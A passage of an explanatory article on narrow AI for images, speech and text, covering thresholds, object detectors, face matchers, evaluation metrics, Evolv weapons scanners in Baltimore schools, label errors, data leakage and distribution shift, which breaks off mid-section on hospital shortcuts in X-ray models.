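# Narrow AI for images, speech and text: how reliable it is and where that matters for safety

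## What is narrow AI, and how does it turn an image or a sentence into a decision?

Narrow AI systems are built and tested for one bounded task, whatever kind of model they run on. Examples are programs that match a face against a gallery of photographs, find pedestrians in a video frame, transcribe speech or filter spam. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many tasks without being rebuilt for each.

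This definition goes by the task, but some writers draw the line elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science by 96 experts, describes narrow AI as specialised for one task or a few very similar ones. But it counts every system that runs on a general-purpose model as general-purpose, even if a developer has adapted the model to a single job. By that rule, a spam filter changes category when its developer rebuilds it on a general-purpose model, even though it does the same work. An advantage of defining narrow AI by task is that people can test how well a system does the task. The boundary is still unclear, because one job can involve several different abilities. A self-driving car has to see, predict and steer, yet *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classes self-driving cars as narrow systems and leaves them out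 of its scope.

People often use "weak AI" to mean narrow AI, but the term originally had a different meaning. The philosopher John Searle (1980) introduced it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* for the view that a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, useful for stating and testing hypotheses precisely. "Strong AI" was his name for the view that a computer with the right program literally is a mind and understands things. Searle had no objection to weak AI but argued against strong AI with a thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room, follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols, and hands out answers that readers cannot tell from a native speaker's. The person understands none of the Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself amount to understanding.

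Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. The program was very narrow, but its admirers still made the strong claim that it understood the stories. "Narrow" here refers only to how many tasks a system can do, which is a separate question from whether it has a mind. The number of tumours a detector misses can be measured without deciding whether it understands them.

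### Three overlapping fields

Most narrow systems for images, speech and text draw on three fields. Pattern recognition uses regularities in data to assign a label or a number to an observation. It can mark a message as spam, identify a letter, estimate a price or label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. The field grew out of statistics and engineering, and the statistician Ronald Fisher published an early method for separating classes with a linear formula in 1936. Image processing turns a picture into another picture, such as a sharper, smaller or less noisy version, or into measurements of what it contains. Natural language processing is computing with written or spoken human language, and includes translation, transcription and sorting texts.

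The fields overlap because pattern recognition is a task, and images and language are kinds of data it can be applied to. A machine that sorts letters by their handwritten addresses needs all three. Image processing straightens the photograph of the envelope and raises the contrast. Pattern recognition assigns each mark its most likely character. Simple language processing then uses a list of real street names to decide whether an upright stroke is an "l" or a "1".

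Image, speech and text systems have also come to share methods. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the transformer, a neural network design that gives some parts of the input more weight than others, has greatly improved translation, image recognition and speech recognition. Developers now combine vision and language in one model, which can caption a photograph or let a person describe a household chore to a robot.

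### From sensor to action

A frame from a car's forward camera might measure 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, or about two million points. The sensor records red, green and blue at each point, so the frame reaches the computer as about 6.2 million numbers. Preprocessing software then corrects the lens distortion, evens out the exposure and shrinks the picture to the size the model accepts, perhaps 640 pixels across. A distant pedestrian who was 30 pixels tall is now 10 pixels tall, and later steps cannot recover the lost detail.

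The model turns these numbers into a score for the input, such as 0.83 for "pedestrian" at a certain spot. The carmaker's engineers have set a threshold, and the software treats any score above it as a detection. With a threshold of 0.5, the software registers a person in the road, but with a threshold of 0.9, it treats the same frame as an empty road. The software may then issue a warning, brake, or do nothing until the next few frames and the other sensors agree.

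Whoever sets the threshold must judge which mistakes are worse. A low threshold makes the car brake for shadows, while a high one makes it miss people, and the picture doesn't determine the right value. Text systems work the same way. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* describes Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026 and that returns probabilities instead of prose. In one example, a shop's software sends Jev a customer's transactions and last message and asks whether the customer is requesting a refund. If the answer is yes with a confidence above, say, 85%, the software then asks which kind of refund the customer prefers. The shop's programmer chooses the 85% and what the software does above and below it.

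In many settings, a person makes the final decision. A radiologist might receive a scan with a region marked, or a detective might receive a list of faces. The system's score may be one piece of evidence among several or the only one.

### Learning from labelled examples

Developers use supervised learning to produce the rule that turns six million numbers into 0.83, rather than writing it themselves. They collect examples, people attach the right answer (the label) to each, and a training program adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the labels. The program does this by changing the weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. For every batch of examples, it computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right label, which is about 0.15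 if that probability was 86% and about 3.0 if it was 5%. The program then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, moves every weight a little in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times.

A model with millions of weights can fit its examples so closely that it does well on them and poorly on anything else. Developers therefore split the labelled data into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to choose between versions, and the test set only at the end. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) split 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative into 25,000 for training, 12,500 for validation and 12,500 for testing. Training ran through its reviews up to four times, and a copy of the model was saved after each pass. Valdes Gonzalez scored each copy by taking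 its validation result and subtracting the gap between its training and validation results. Under that rule, a copy with 99 in training and 93 in validation would score 87 and lose to a copy with 94 and 92, which would score 90. All three parts came from one collection, so a good test result shows that a classifier can handle more reviews like the ones in that collection.

A model trained this way learns how the annotators applied each label, which can differ from what the label's name suggests. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested Jev on 46 published English test sets without training it on their labels. In one set, on hate speech, the annotators had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups and the supremacy of the writer's own group. They gave that label to 150 of the test posts, while Jev, which had only the label's name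 to go on, gave it to 85. A classifier trained on a few thousand of those annotators' decisions can pick up their convention without anyone stating it, along with any consistent mistakes.

Until the early 2010s, engineers designed features by hand, such as the directions of edges in each patch of a picture or the count of certain words in an email, and training only decided how much each feature should weigh. In deep learning, which passes data through many layers of a neural network, the features are learned in training too. In a typical image model, the early layers learn to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that deep learning cut the error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 26% to less than 3%. But learned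 features are harder to understand than hand-made ones, which engineers could read and argue about. A learned feature is a pattern spread over thousands of weights, and finding out what it responds to is a research project of its own.

### An object detector

An object detector computes what is in a picture and where. It is trained on pictures in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labelled each box with a class. In use, the network turns a picture into a coarse grid, with a few hundred numbers in each cell summarising the patch around it. The last layers use these numbers to compute candidate boxes. Each box is described by four numbers (the two coordinates of its centre, its width and its height) and has a score for each class.

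One frame can yield thousands of candidates, most with scores near zero, and the software drops everything below the threshold. What remains often includes several boxes around the same person. To remove the duplicates, the software divides the area that two boxes share by the area that they cover together. Take two boxes 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, one of them 10 pixels to the right of the other. They share 90 × 200 = 18,000 pixels and together cover 22,000, so the overlap is 0.82. If that exceeds a limit, often around 0.5, the software keeps the box with the higher score and deletes the other. (Some newer detectors learn to give one box per object and skip this step.)

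The result is a short list of objects with their positions and scores, such as a pedestrian at 0.83 and a car at 0.97. Two people walking close together can be listed as one if their boxes overlap enough. If all of a cyclist's boxes score below the threshold, the cyclist is not listed, so the software that plans the car's path cannot distinguish a missed cyclist from a clear lane.

### A face matcher

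A face matcher converts each face into an embedding, a list of often 512 numbers that represents the face as a point in a space. It cannot choose from a fixed set of classes, because most of the people it has to match were not in its training data. Software first finds the face in the photograph, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes are at standard positions, and the network computes the embedding from the result. The network is trained on several pictures of each of a large number of people, and training adjusts its weights so that pictures of the same person have embeddings close together and pictures of different people have embeddings far apart.

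If every embedding has length 1, a common way to score the similarity of two faces is to multiply their embeddings number by number and add up the products. For example, using three numbers instead of 512, suppose the photograph's embedding is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its score against a stored face at (0.8, 0.6, 0) is 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. Its score against another at (0, 0.6, 0.8) is 0 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.48.

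A passport gate makes one such comparison, between the traveller and the passport photograph, and opens if the score reaches the threshold. A police search compares one photograph with every face in a gallery and returns the highest-scoring matches, perhaps twenty names. Adding a person to the gallery takes one new embedding and no new training, which is why galleries can grow so large. A ranked list always has somebody in first place, even when the person in the photograph is not in the gallery, so a search can report no match only if it also applies a threshold.

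### A text classifier, with numbers

A text classifier first splits a message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. Valdes Gonzalez used models of the BERT family, which are small language models that classify text but do not generate it. The software places a special marker in front of the text. Each layer of the network mixes information between positions, so the vector for "back" comes to depend on the word "money" before it. By the last layer, the marker's vector serves as a summary of the whole message. A final layer multiplies this summary by one set of weights for each class to give one raw output per class.

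Raw outputs can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw output and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a shop's classifier has three classes, and a customer writes "I want my money back".

| Class | Raw output *z* | *e* to the power *z* | Probability |
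|---|---|---|---|
| Refund request | 3.1 | 22.20 | 0.858 |
| Delivery question | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.095 |
| Anything else | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.047 |

The middle column adds up to 25.88, and 22.20 divided by 25.88 is 0.858. If the threshold is 0.85, the software opens a refund. If the customer words the message slightly differently, so that the first raw output is 2.9 and the others are unchanged, the probability falls to 0.832 and the message goes to a clerk. This small change in the model's output changes what happens to the customer, even though "refund request" is still by far the most likely class.

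Softmax probabilities add up to 1 whatever the input. A message in a language absent from the training data still gets three probabilities, and one of them may well be high. Softmax also does not guarantee that messages given a 0.86 probability of being refund requests will turn out to be refund requests 86 times in 100, a property engineers call calibration.

### Why narrow systems stay in use

A chatbot can sort these messages too, but the most obvious reason not to use one is cost. At January 2026 prices, Valdes Gonzalez estimated that sorting a million film reviews would cost $12.44 with the cheapest of the small trained models, $843 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and $1,175 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two large models, both now old, did slightly better than the small ones on film reviews (96.5 against 94.8 on a 100-point accuracy measure) but worse on sorting news by topic (91.4 against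 94.6). The small models were faster on short snippets, taking about 100 to 150 milliseconds against 330 to 1,390 for the large ones. On full-length reviews, however, GPT-4o was faster than two of the three small models, which ran on modest hardware.

Such price differences determine the design when volumes are huge. The internet company Cloudflare says it checks 3.5 billion website scripts a day for malicious code (Digital Watch, *Cloudflare adds LLM layer to client-side security detection pipeline*). At GPT-4o's price for a film review, checking each script once would cost nearly $3 million a day. Cloudflare uses a narrow model to screen every script and passes only the suspicious ones to a large language model, which rechecks them to weed out false alarms. This is cheap, but the large model never checks the malicious scripts that the narrow model misses.

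The cost argument is weakening somewhat. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), claims that Jev is about a hundred times faster and more efficient than existing language models at similar intelligence on such tasks, and that it cannot hallucinate. The hallucination claim is true only in the sense that Jev writes no text, but it can still pick the wrong label. Outside evidence on price comes from Šuppa and Kopčan, who paid a median of five cents per thousand items, or $50 per million. That is not far above the small models' costs, though the texts differed.

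With a prompt and no training on the task, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46 test sets. On the 38 where that method had been trained on the task's own labels, Jev did so on only 4. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) reports a similar gap for sorting 2,000 violent events by type. A small model trained on such events got 79.7% right, while the best commercial model without that training got 65.9%. The commercial models' prompts contained no worked examples, and adding some would probably have improved their results.

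Some organisations care most that a model's behaviour stays fixed. A company that keeps its own trained classifier can number each version, reproduce last year's decisions and return to an older version when an update goes wrong. Valdes Gonzalez points out that a model used through a provider's interface can change without the customer doing anything. This is a good argument against renting a model, but it is weaker against general-purpose models in general, since anyone can download an open one and keep it unchanged.

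A system with a bounded task is also easier to certify. A medical device regulator can assess a product for a stated use, such as marking suspected tumours on mammograms, because a trial can test it on a representative sample of cases. The *International AI Safety Report* cites the breadth of possible uses as a reason the risks of general-purpose AI are hard to manage: one system may give medical advice, look for flaws in computer code and generate photographs, and nobody can anticipate and test every use that matters.

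Narrow systems also work inside general-purpose products. Developers often add a filter to a chatbot to detect and block harmful inputs or outputs. The filter is a text classifier with a threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists other bounded decisions, such as which of five tools a software agent should use next and how urgent a support ticket is on a scale from 1 to 5.

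Many narrow products are now also built on general-purpose models. Clef, Cloudflare's rival to Jev, is a further-trained version of Qwen3.8-27B, an open general-purpose language model. When Šuppa and Kopčan trained that same Qwen model on 500 labelled examples per task, it closed a median 97% of the gap between Jev with a bare prompt and the published methods. Small models of the BERT type closed 59% with the same examples. For a developer with few labels, the most accurate narrow system may be a general-purpose model with a little training for one job. Its maker still has to test it on that job to find out whether it is also more reliable in use.

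## What does a test score say about a system in use?

To test a narrow system, its makers run it on examples with known answers and count the mistakes it makes in each direction. Imagine a scanner that looks for weapons on people walking through a doorway. The testers send through 1,000 people with a weapon and 1,000 without. The scanner raises an alert for 990 of the armed people and for one of the unarmed. These four counts form a confusion matrix:

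| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 990 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) |
| No weapon | 1 (false positive) | 999 (true negatives) |

Recall is the share of weapons that the scanner found, here 990 out of 1,000, or 99%. The false positive rate is the share of unarmed people who set it off, 1 out of 1,000, or 0.1%. Precision is the share of alerts that were correct, 990 out of 991, or 99.9%. People also quote accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, but it is a poor guide when one class is rare. If one person in 100,000 carries a weapon, a broken scanner that never raises an alert is 99.999% accurate. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of correct answers in each class. The broken scanner would score 50%.

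Recall and the false positive rate each use a single row of the table, so they do not depend on the proportion of people in the test who were armed. Precision uses both rows, and it was 99.9% partly because half the people in the test carried a weapon, a much higher proportion than at any ordinary doorway.

### From the test to the doorway

Suppose that *N* people walk through the scanner in use and that a share *b* of them, the base rate, carry a weapon. With recall *r*, the scanner raises *rbN* correct alerts. With a false positive rate *f*, it also raises *f*(1 − *b*)*N* false ones. Precision is the number of correct alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and *N* cancels out:

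$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

If one person in 100,000 is armed, then 100 people in 10 million carry a weapon, and the scanner finds 99 of them. It also stops 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, or about 10,000 people. So 99 of roughly 10,100 alerts are right, or about 1%, even though recall and the false positive rate are the same as in the test. For half of the alerts to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, the same as the base rate.

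A system with 1% precision can still be useful. A person who triggers an alert is about a thousand times more likely to be armed than the average visitor, and if a guard only looks into a bag, one needless search per 1,000 visitors is a small burden. The same precision would be unacceptable if guards drew their guns at every alert.

### Weapons scanners in Baltimore's schools

Scanners in real schools raise far more false alarms than this. Baltimore has 53 Evolv scanners in 27 high schools, according to WCBM's *Baltimore City Schools says AI weapons detection technology only used at school*. They detect hidden objects as people walk through with their bags on, unlike camera software that looks for visible guns. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports about 14,000 entries each morning, roughly 30% of which set off an alert. That is about 4,200 alerts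 a morning, nearly all for things like laptops, cans and drink containers. School officials told the city council that the scanners had found no weapon in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one. The false positive rate is also roughly 30%, since few students carry weapons, and that is 300 times the rate of the imagined scanner.

An earlier pilot in six schools did find weapons. Baltimore Fishbowl's *Baltimore City considers new weapons detection system for all public high schools* reports over 73,000 scans, over 17,500 alerts and ten weapons. The article says 1% of alerts were correct, but ten out of 17,500 is about 0.06%.

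None of these figures gives the scanners' recall, because nobody knows how many weapons got past them. The district's chief of staff, Alison Perkins-Cohen, said that the system seems to work as a deterrent. Deterrence would explain a year without a find, but so would scanners that missed every weapon that came through. To tell the difference, testers have to carry many known weapons through the scanners. A scanner that misses a share *m* of weapons finds all of *n* with probability (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*. So testers need about 300 weapons without a miss to show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 99%.

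False alarms can also lower recall indirectly. Baltimore students take out laptops, binders and metal glasses cases before walking through the scanner so that these don't set it off. One student told GovTech that others could hide knives in binders that nobody scans.

Alert rates vary a lot from place to place. In Upper Darby, Pennsylvania, almost 800,000 school entries produced 70,000 alerts, or 9%, CBS News reports. A pilot in New York subway stations produced 118 false positives and found 12 knives and no guns in about 3,000 searches, according to ArcaMax. About 4% of those searches raised an alert, and 9% of the alerts were correct. The alert rate may have been lower in the subway because passengers carry fewer laptops and binders than students do.

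Base rates vary as well. Louisville Public Media (2023) quotes Evolv's claim that it screened 350 million people in 2022 and detected 176,000 weapons, or about one per 2,000 people. At that base rate, the imagined scanner's precision would be 33% instead of 1%. But Evolv's total combines schools with ballparks and arenas, so a school needs its own base rate to estimate what share of its alerts will be correct.

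### Choosing a threshold

Evolv's customers can change the scanner's sensitivity, which works as a threshold. In October 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a seven-inch knife past the scanners at school and stabbed a classmate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in a complaint against Evolv that officials then raised the sensitivity and got a 50% false alarm rate.

Some trade-off between missed cases and false alarms is unavoidable. Anything that scores above a high threshold also scores above a lower one, so lowering the threshold can only add alerts, both right and wrong. Engineers plot recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold and call the result a ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar). The curve runs from the corner where the system flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Flagging at random gives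 a straight diagonal, and a good system's curve bends towards the corner with full recall and no false positives. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve, and a better curve requires a better sensor or model.

Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the AUC covers all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, built a tool that searches image collections for copies of test pictures. The tool's AUC was still 0.98 when they cropped, rotated or recoloured the pictures, but at the threshold they chose for near-identical copies, it found only 16% of the altered pictures. A strict threshold made sense because comparing 5,000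 pictures with a collection of 31,783 makes about 159 million pairs, and a false positive rate of 1% would have produced 1.6 million false matches.

Where to stand on the curve depends on what each error costs. If a person is armed with probability *p*, not searching them has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed weapon, and searching them has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a needless search. Searching is worthwhile when

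$$p > \frac{C_{\text{search}}}{C_{\text{search}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

A school that considers a missed weapon as bad as 10,000 needless searches should search anyone whose chance of being armed is above about 1 in 10,000. By that standard, the alerts in Baltimore's pilot were on average worth following up, since 1 in 1,750 led to a weapon. A school that considers a missed weapon only as bad as 1,000 needless searches would conclude that they were not.

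The FTC alleged that Evolv's advertising concealed this trade-off. According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), the complaint alleged that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity, and that the false positive rate reached 50% at settings high enough to detect them reliably. Recall and false positive rate can only be interpreted together if they were measured at the same setting. Ferguson writes that the FTC also alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment behind a report it promoted as fully independent validation, and had worked with the testers to remove negative findings.

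Evolv settled in November 2024 without admitting or denying the allegations. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars the company from making claims about detection or false alarms without competent and reliable evidence. It also gave some school customers the right to cancel their contracts, but not those that had bought 15 or more scanners or had first run a pilot of at least 30 days. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, Evolv replied that the FTC had challenged its past marketing and not the "core efficacy" of its products. The settlement does not establish how well the scanners work. They do catch some weapons. In January 2025, a scanner led to the arrest of a student with a loaded gun in his backpack, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons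 Detection, Questions Persist*. Evolv now counts more than 1,300 school buildings among its customers.

### Scoring boxes and transcripts

An object detector can identify an object correctly but draw its box in the wrong place. Testers therefore compare each box with the one an annotator drew, using intersection over union, the same overlap ratio that detectors use to remove duplicates. A box usually counts as correct if the ratio is at least 0.5 and the class is right. This standard is loose, since a box of the correct size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width just passes.

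The usual summary score for detectors is mean average precision. Suppose a test set contains three pedestrians. The testers sort the detector's boxes by score and go down the list. The first box is correct, the second is a lamp post, the third is correct, and the detector never finds the last pedestrian. Precision was 1/1 when the detector found the first pedestrian and 2/3 when it found the second, and the missed pedestrian counts as 0. Average precision is the mean of these three numbers, 0.56. (Some benchmarks smooth the numbers first.) The testers do the same for every class and take the mean. If the detector scores 0.90 on cars, its mean average precision over the two classes is 0.73, a respectable score even though it missed one of the three pedestrians. Like the AUC, mean average precision summarizes performance over many thresholds, but a detector in a car on the road uses only one.

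For speech recognition, the standard measure is the word error rate. Software lines up the transcript with a correct one and counts the words that the system substituted (*S*), deleted (*D*) and inserted (*I*), then divides by the number of words in the correct transcript:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

If a doctor says "do not give the patient aspirin" and the system writes "do not give a patient aspirin", it has made one error in six words, a word error rate of 17%. The rate is the same if it writes "do give the patient aspirin", which reverses the instruction.

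### Wrong labels

All of these measures assume that the labels in the test set are correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Their software flagged examples where a trained model's predictions contradicted the label, and five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest sets. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. In ImageNet, the photograph collection that helped establish deep learning, about 6% were wrong.

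That was a minimum, since nobody checked the examples the software had not flagged. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabeled all 50,000 of ImageNet's validation pictures from scratch. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and a third of the pictures showed objects from several classes, though the original labels allow only one. With the new labels, the accuracy of OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, a vision model trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 91%. Part of GPT-5.4's gain came from a more generous rule that counts any object in the picture as a right answer. But a model trained on ImageNet has probably also learned its annotators' habits, including the bad ones, which would have raised its score on the old test.

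Wrong labels matter most when models are already good, because they then account for much of the remaining error. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined the 1,892 ImageNet pictures that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict from the relabelling, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are the hard cases a researcher would look for. This is a problem for benchmarks that developers build from pictures that models fail on. In one of them, ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the pictures taken from ImageNet had no correct answer in the key.

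How much such corrections affect the choice between models depends on the benchmark. Correcting those ImageNet-Hard answers moved the top ten models by at most two places, and Northcutt and colleagues found that corrections left the rankings on the full ImageNet test unchanged. But *RePOPE* (2025) corrected a test of whether models can tell if a given object is in a picture, and reports that some models near the top of the ranking fell to the bottom. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found only a weak correlation between rankings before and after correction for systems that turn questions into database queries.

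### Test data in the training set

A test is also less useful if the model was trained on the test items or close copies of them. Ramos and colleagues found this overlap in every image collection they examined, affecting up to 10% of test pictures. Most were near-identical copies, which a search for exact duplicates would miss.

In medicine, test data often leaks into training because the same patient appears in both sets. A brain scan consists of many slices, and if a developer splits them at random, slices of the same tumour end up in both the training and test sets. Li and Oluwadare (2026) measured the effect in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, using 3,064 slices from 233 patients. They trained four networks twice, once with each patient's slices kept together and once with the slices mixed. Mixing raised balanced accuracy by 3 to 5 points. For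 one network it rose from 93.9% to 98.2%, which makes the error rate look less than a third of its real size.

The effect can be much larger. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, describes an experiment in which accuracy fell from 94% to 66% once no patient was in both the training and test sets. Only two of the 44 studies met all three of the review's criteria for credible results. Practice may be better elsewhere, or improving. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rates 85 of 91 brain-imaging studies as at low risk of leakage, though it had to rely on what those studies reported about their own data.

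Deleting the duplicates can leave the larger problem in place. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, found that 28.8% of the test pictures in a popular brain-tumour collection had a near-duplicate in the training set. When they removed these, the models' balanced accuracy changed by less than one point on average. But of the test pictures they could trace to a patient, 95.5% came from someone who was also in the training set, which removing duplicates does not fix. They also trained a simple model on file properties alone, such as picture size and compression settings. It distinguished tumour from no tumour with 95.9% balanced accuracy, because the two kinds of picture came from different sources. The image networks never see these file properties, but the sources may have left traces in the pixels too.

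### What an average hides

Even on a clean test set, an average score is misleading if the system does badly on rare cases. Volkov and colleagues also marked the pictures in which the object is a toy, a drawing or some other imitation. Of the 31,448 pictures that each show a single class of object, 410 were imitations. The model EffNetV2 was right on 88.8% of the full set but only 79.0% of the imitations. If it had got all 410 wrong, its overall score would have dropped by about one point.

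The same happens with groups of people. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 4% of words wrong for most speakers and 20% for speakers with a certain accent, who supply 5% of the words in the test. Its overall word error rate is 4.8%, which doesn't reveal the gap. Reporting errors separately for each group does. False positives and misses also need separate rates, because two groups can have the same accuracy even if one gets mostly false positives and the other mostly misses. The difference matters in face recognition, where a false match can make an innocent person a suspect but a missed match cannot. Testers also have to recruit enough people from each group. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no errors among 30 people is still compatible with an error rate of about 10%.

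Most test scores also give every error the same weight. An average over a driving test set, for example, counts mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow the same as mistaking a van for a lorry. Safety engineers instead treat some failures as more serious than others. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) describes the car industry's standard, which grades a possible failure by the severity of the injuries, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could keep control. Only the worst combination of the three gets the strictest grade.

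Lohn also compared benchmark results with the failure rates that such standards allow. A classifier that handles ten pictures a second would need 99.999997% accuracy to make no more than one error in 1,000 hours, which is a lenient target by aviation standards. The best ImageNet models at the time were wrong on more than one picture in ten. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a car does not crash every time its software misreads a frame, and Lohn notes that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts if the parts fail independently. But errors on successive frames from one camera are not independent. If a detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing once, it may well miss the same pedestrian in the next twenty frames. The per-picture error rate would be the same if those misses were spread harmlessly over an hour.

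## Why do systems that pass their tests fail in new places?

A test on held-out data predicts performance in use only if the cases in use come from the same distribution as the test cases. That means each kind of case has to turn up about as often as in the test and have the same right answer. Developers can ensure this within one dataset by splitting it at random into training and test sets, but they can't ensure it for next winter's roads or another hospital's patients. Engineers call it a distribution shift when the data a system receives in use differs from its training and test data.

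For an input *x* with the correct label *y*, there are two ways to write the distribution:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

If *P*(*x*) changes, the inputs look different, but the right answer for each one stays the same. For example, a pedestrian in falling snow is still a pedestrian, but a detector trained in a sunny city may have learned from very few such pictures.

Precision can fall in a new place because the base rate, *P*(*y*), is different. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% showed pneumonia. They tested it there and on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. With recall set at 95% in both places, precision was 48% at Mount Sinai and 1.4% at the NIH. The false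 positive rate also rose, from 57% to over 82%, but this explains little of the fall, because precision at the NIH would have been only 2% even with a false positive rate of 57%.

If *P*(*y* | *x*) changes, the same input has a different right answer. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays counted one as pneumonia if the radiologist's report merely mentioned the possibility. The NIH labels were stricter, so the same doubtful X-ray could be positive at one hospital and negative at the other, and no model could get it right at both without knowing where it came from.

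Small changes in its surroundings can make a system fail. The National Academies describe a drone-racing system that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the track changed slightly, human champions easily beat it.

### A test set rebuilt from the same recipe

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set and tried to match the distribution of the original. They collected pictures from Flickr, the original source of ImageNet's photographs, that were uploaded in a similar period. They gave crowd workers the original instructions and chose 10,000 pictures. Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss they equate with about five years of progress in the field.

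With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for about one point. A more worrying explanation was that researchers had spent a decade tuning their models to the old test. In that case the newest models, with the most tuning behind them, should have gained little on the new pictures. But each extra point on the old test came with more than a point on the new one:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

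By this formula, a model that scores 60% on the old test loses 13.6 points on the new one, and a model that scores 80% loses 11.4. The most likely cause is that the new pictures were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest candidate pictures, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old test. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the old test was a good guide to which model was better. But it overstated how often the models would be right on new pictures, even ones from the same website.

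### Shortcuts

Harder pictures make a model somewhat worse, but a model that has learned a cue unrelated to the task can fail much more badly. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures that followed the same pattern, but it fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions.

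At least three rules solve the training set, which can be sorted by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also solve any test set drawn from the same distribution, so no such test can distinguish between them. Nothing in the data makes shape the right rule, although people assume it is the intended one.

Real image collections contain similar patterns. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a classifier trained on them can miss a cow on a beach or label an empty green hillside as a herd of sheep. Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues recount an experiment in which rats seemed to tell subtle colours apart in a maze, until researchers controlled for the smell of the paint.

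### X-rays that gave away the hospital

In the pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues found a shortcut that nobody had deliberately put in the data. They used 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai, the NIH and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH data together had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

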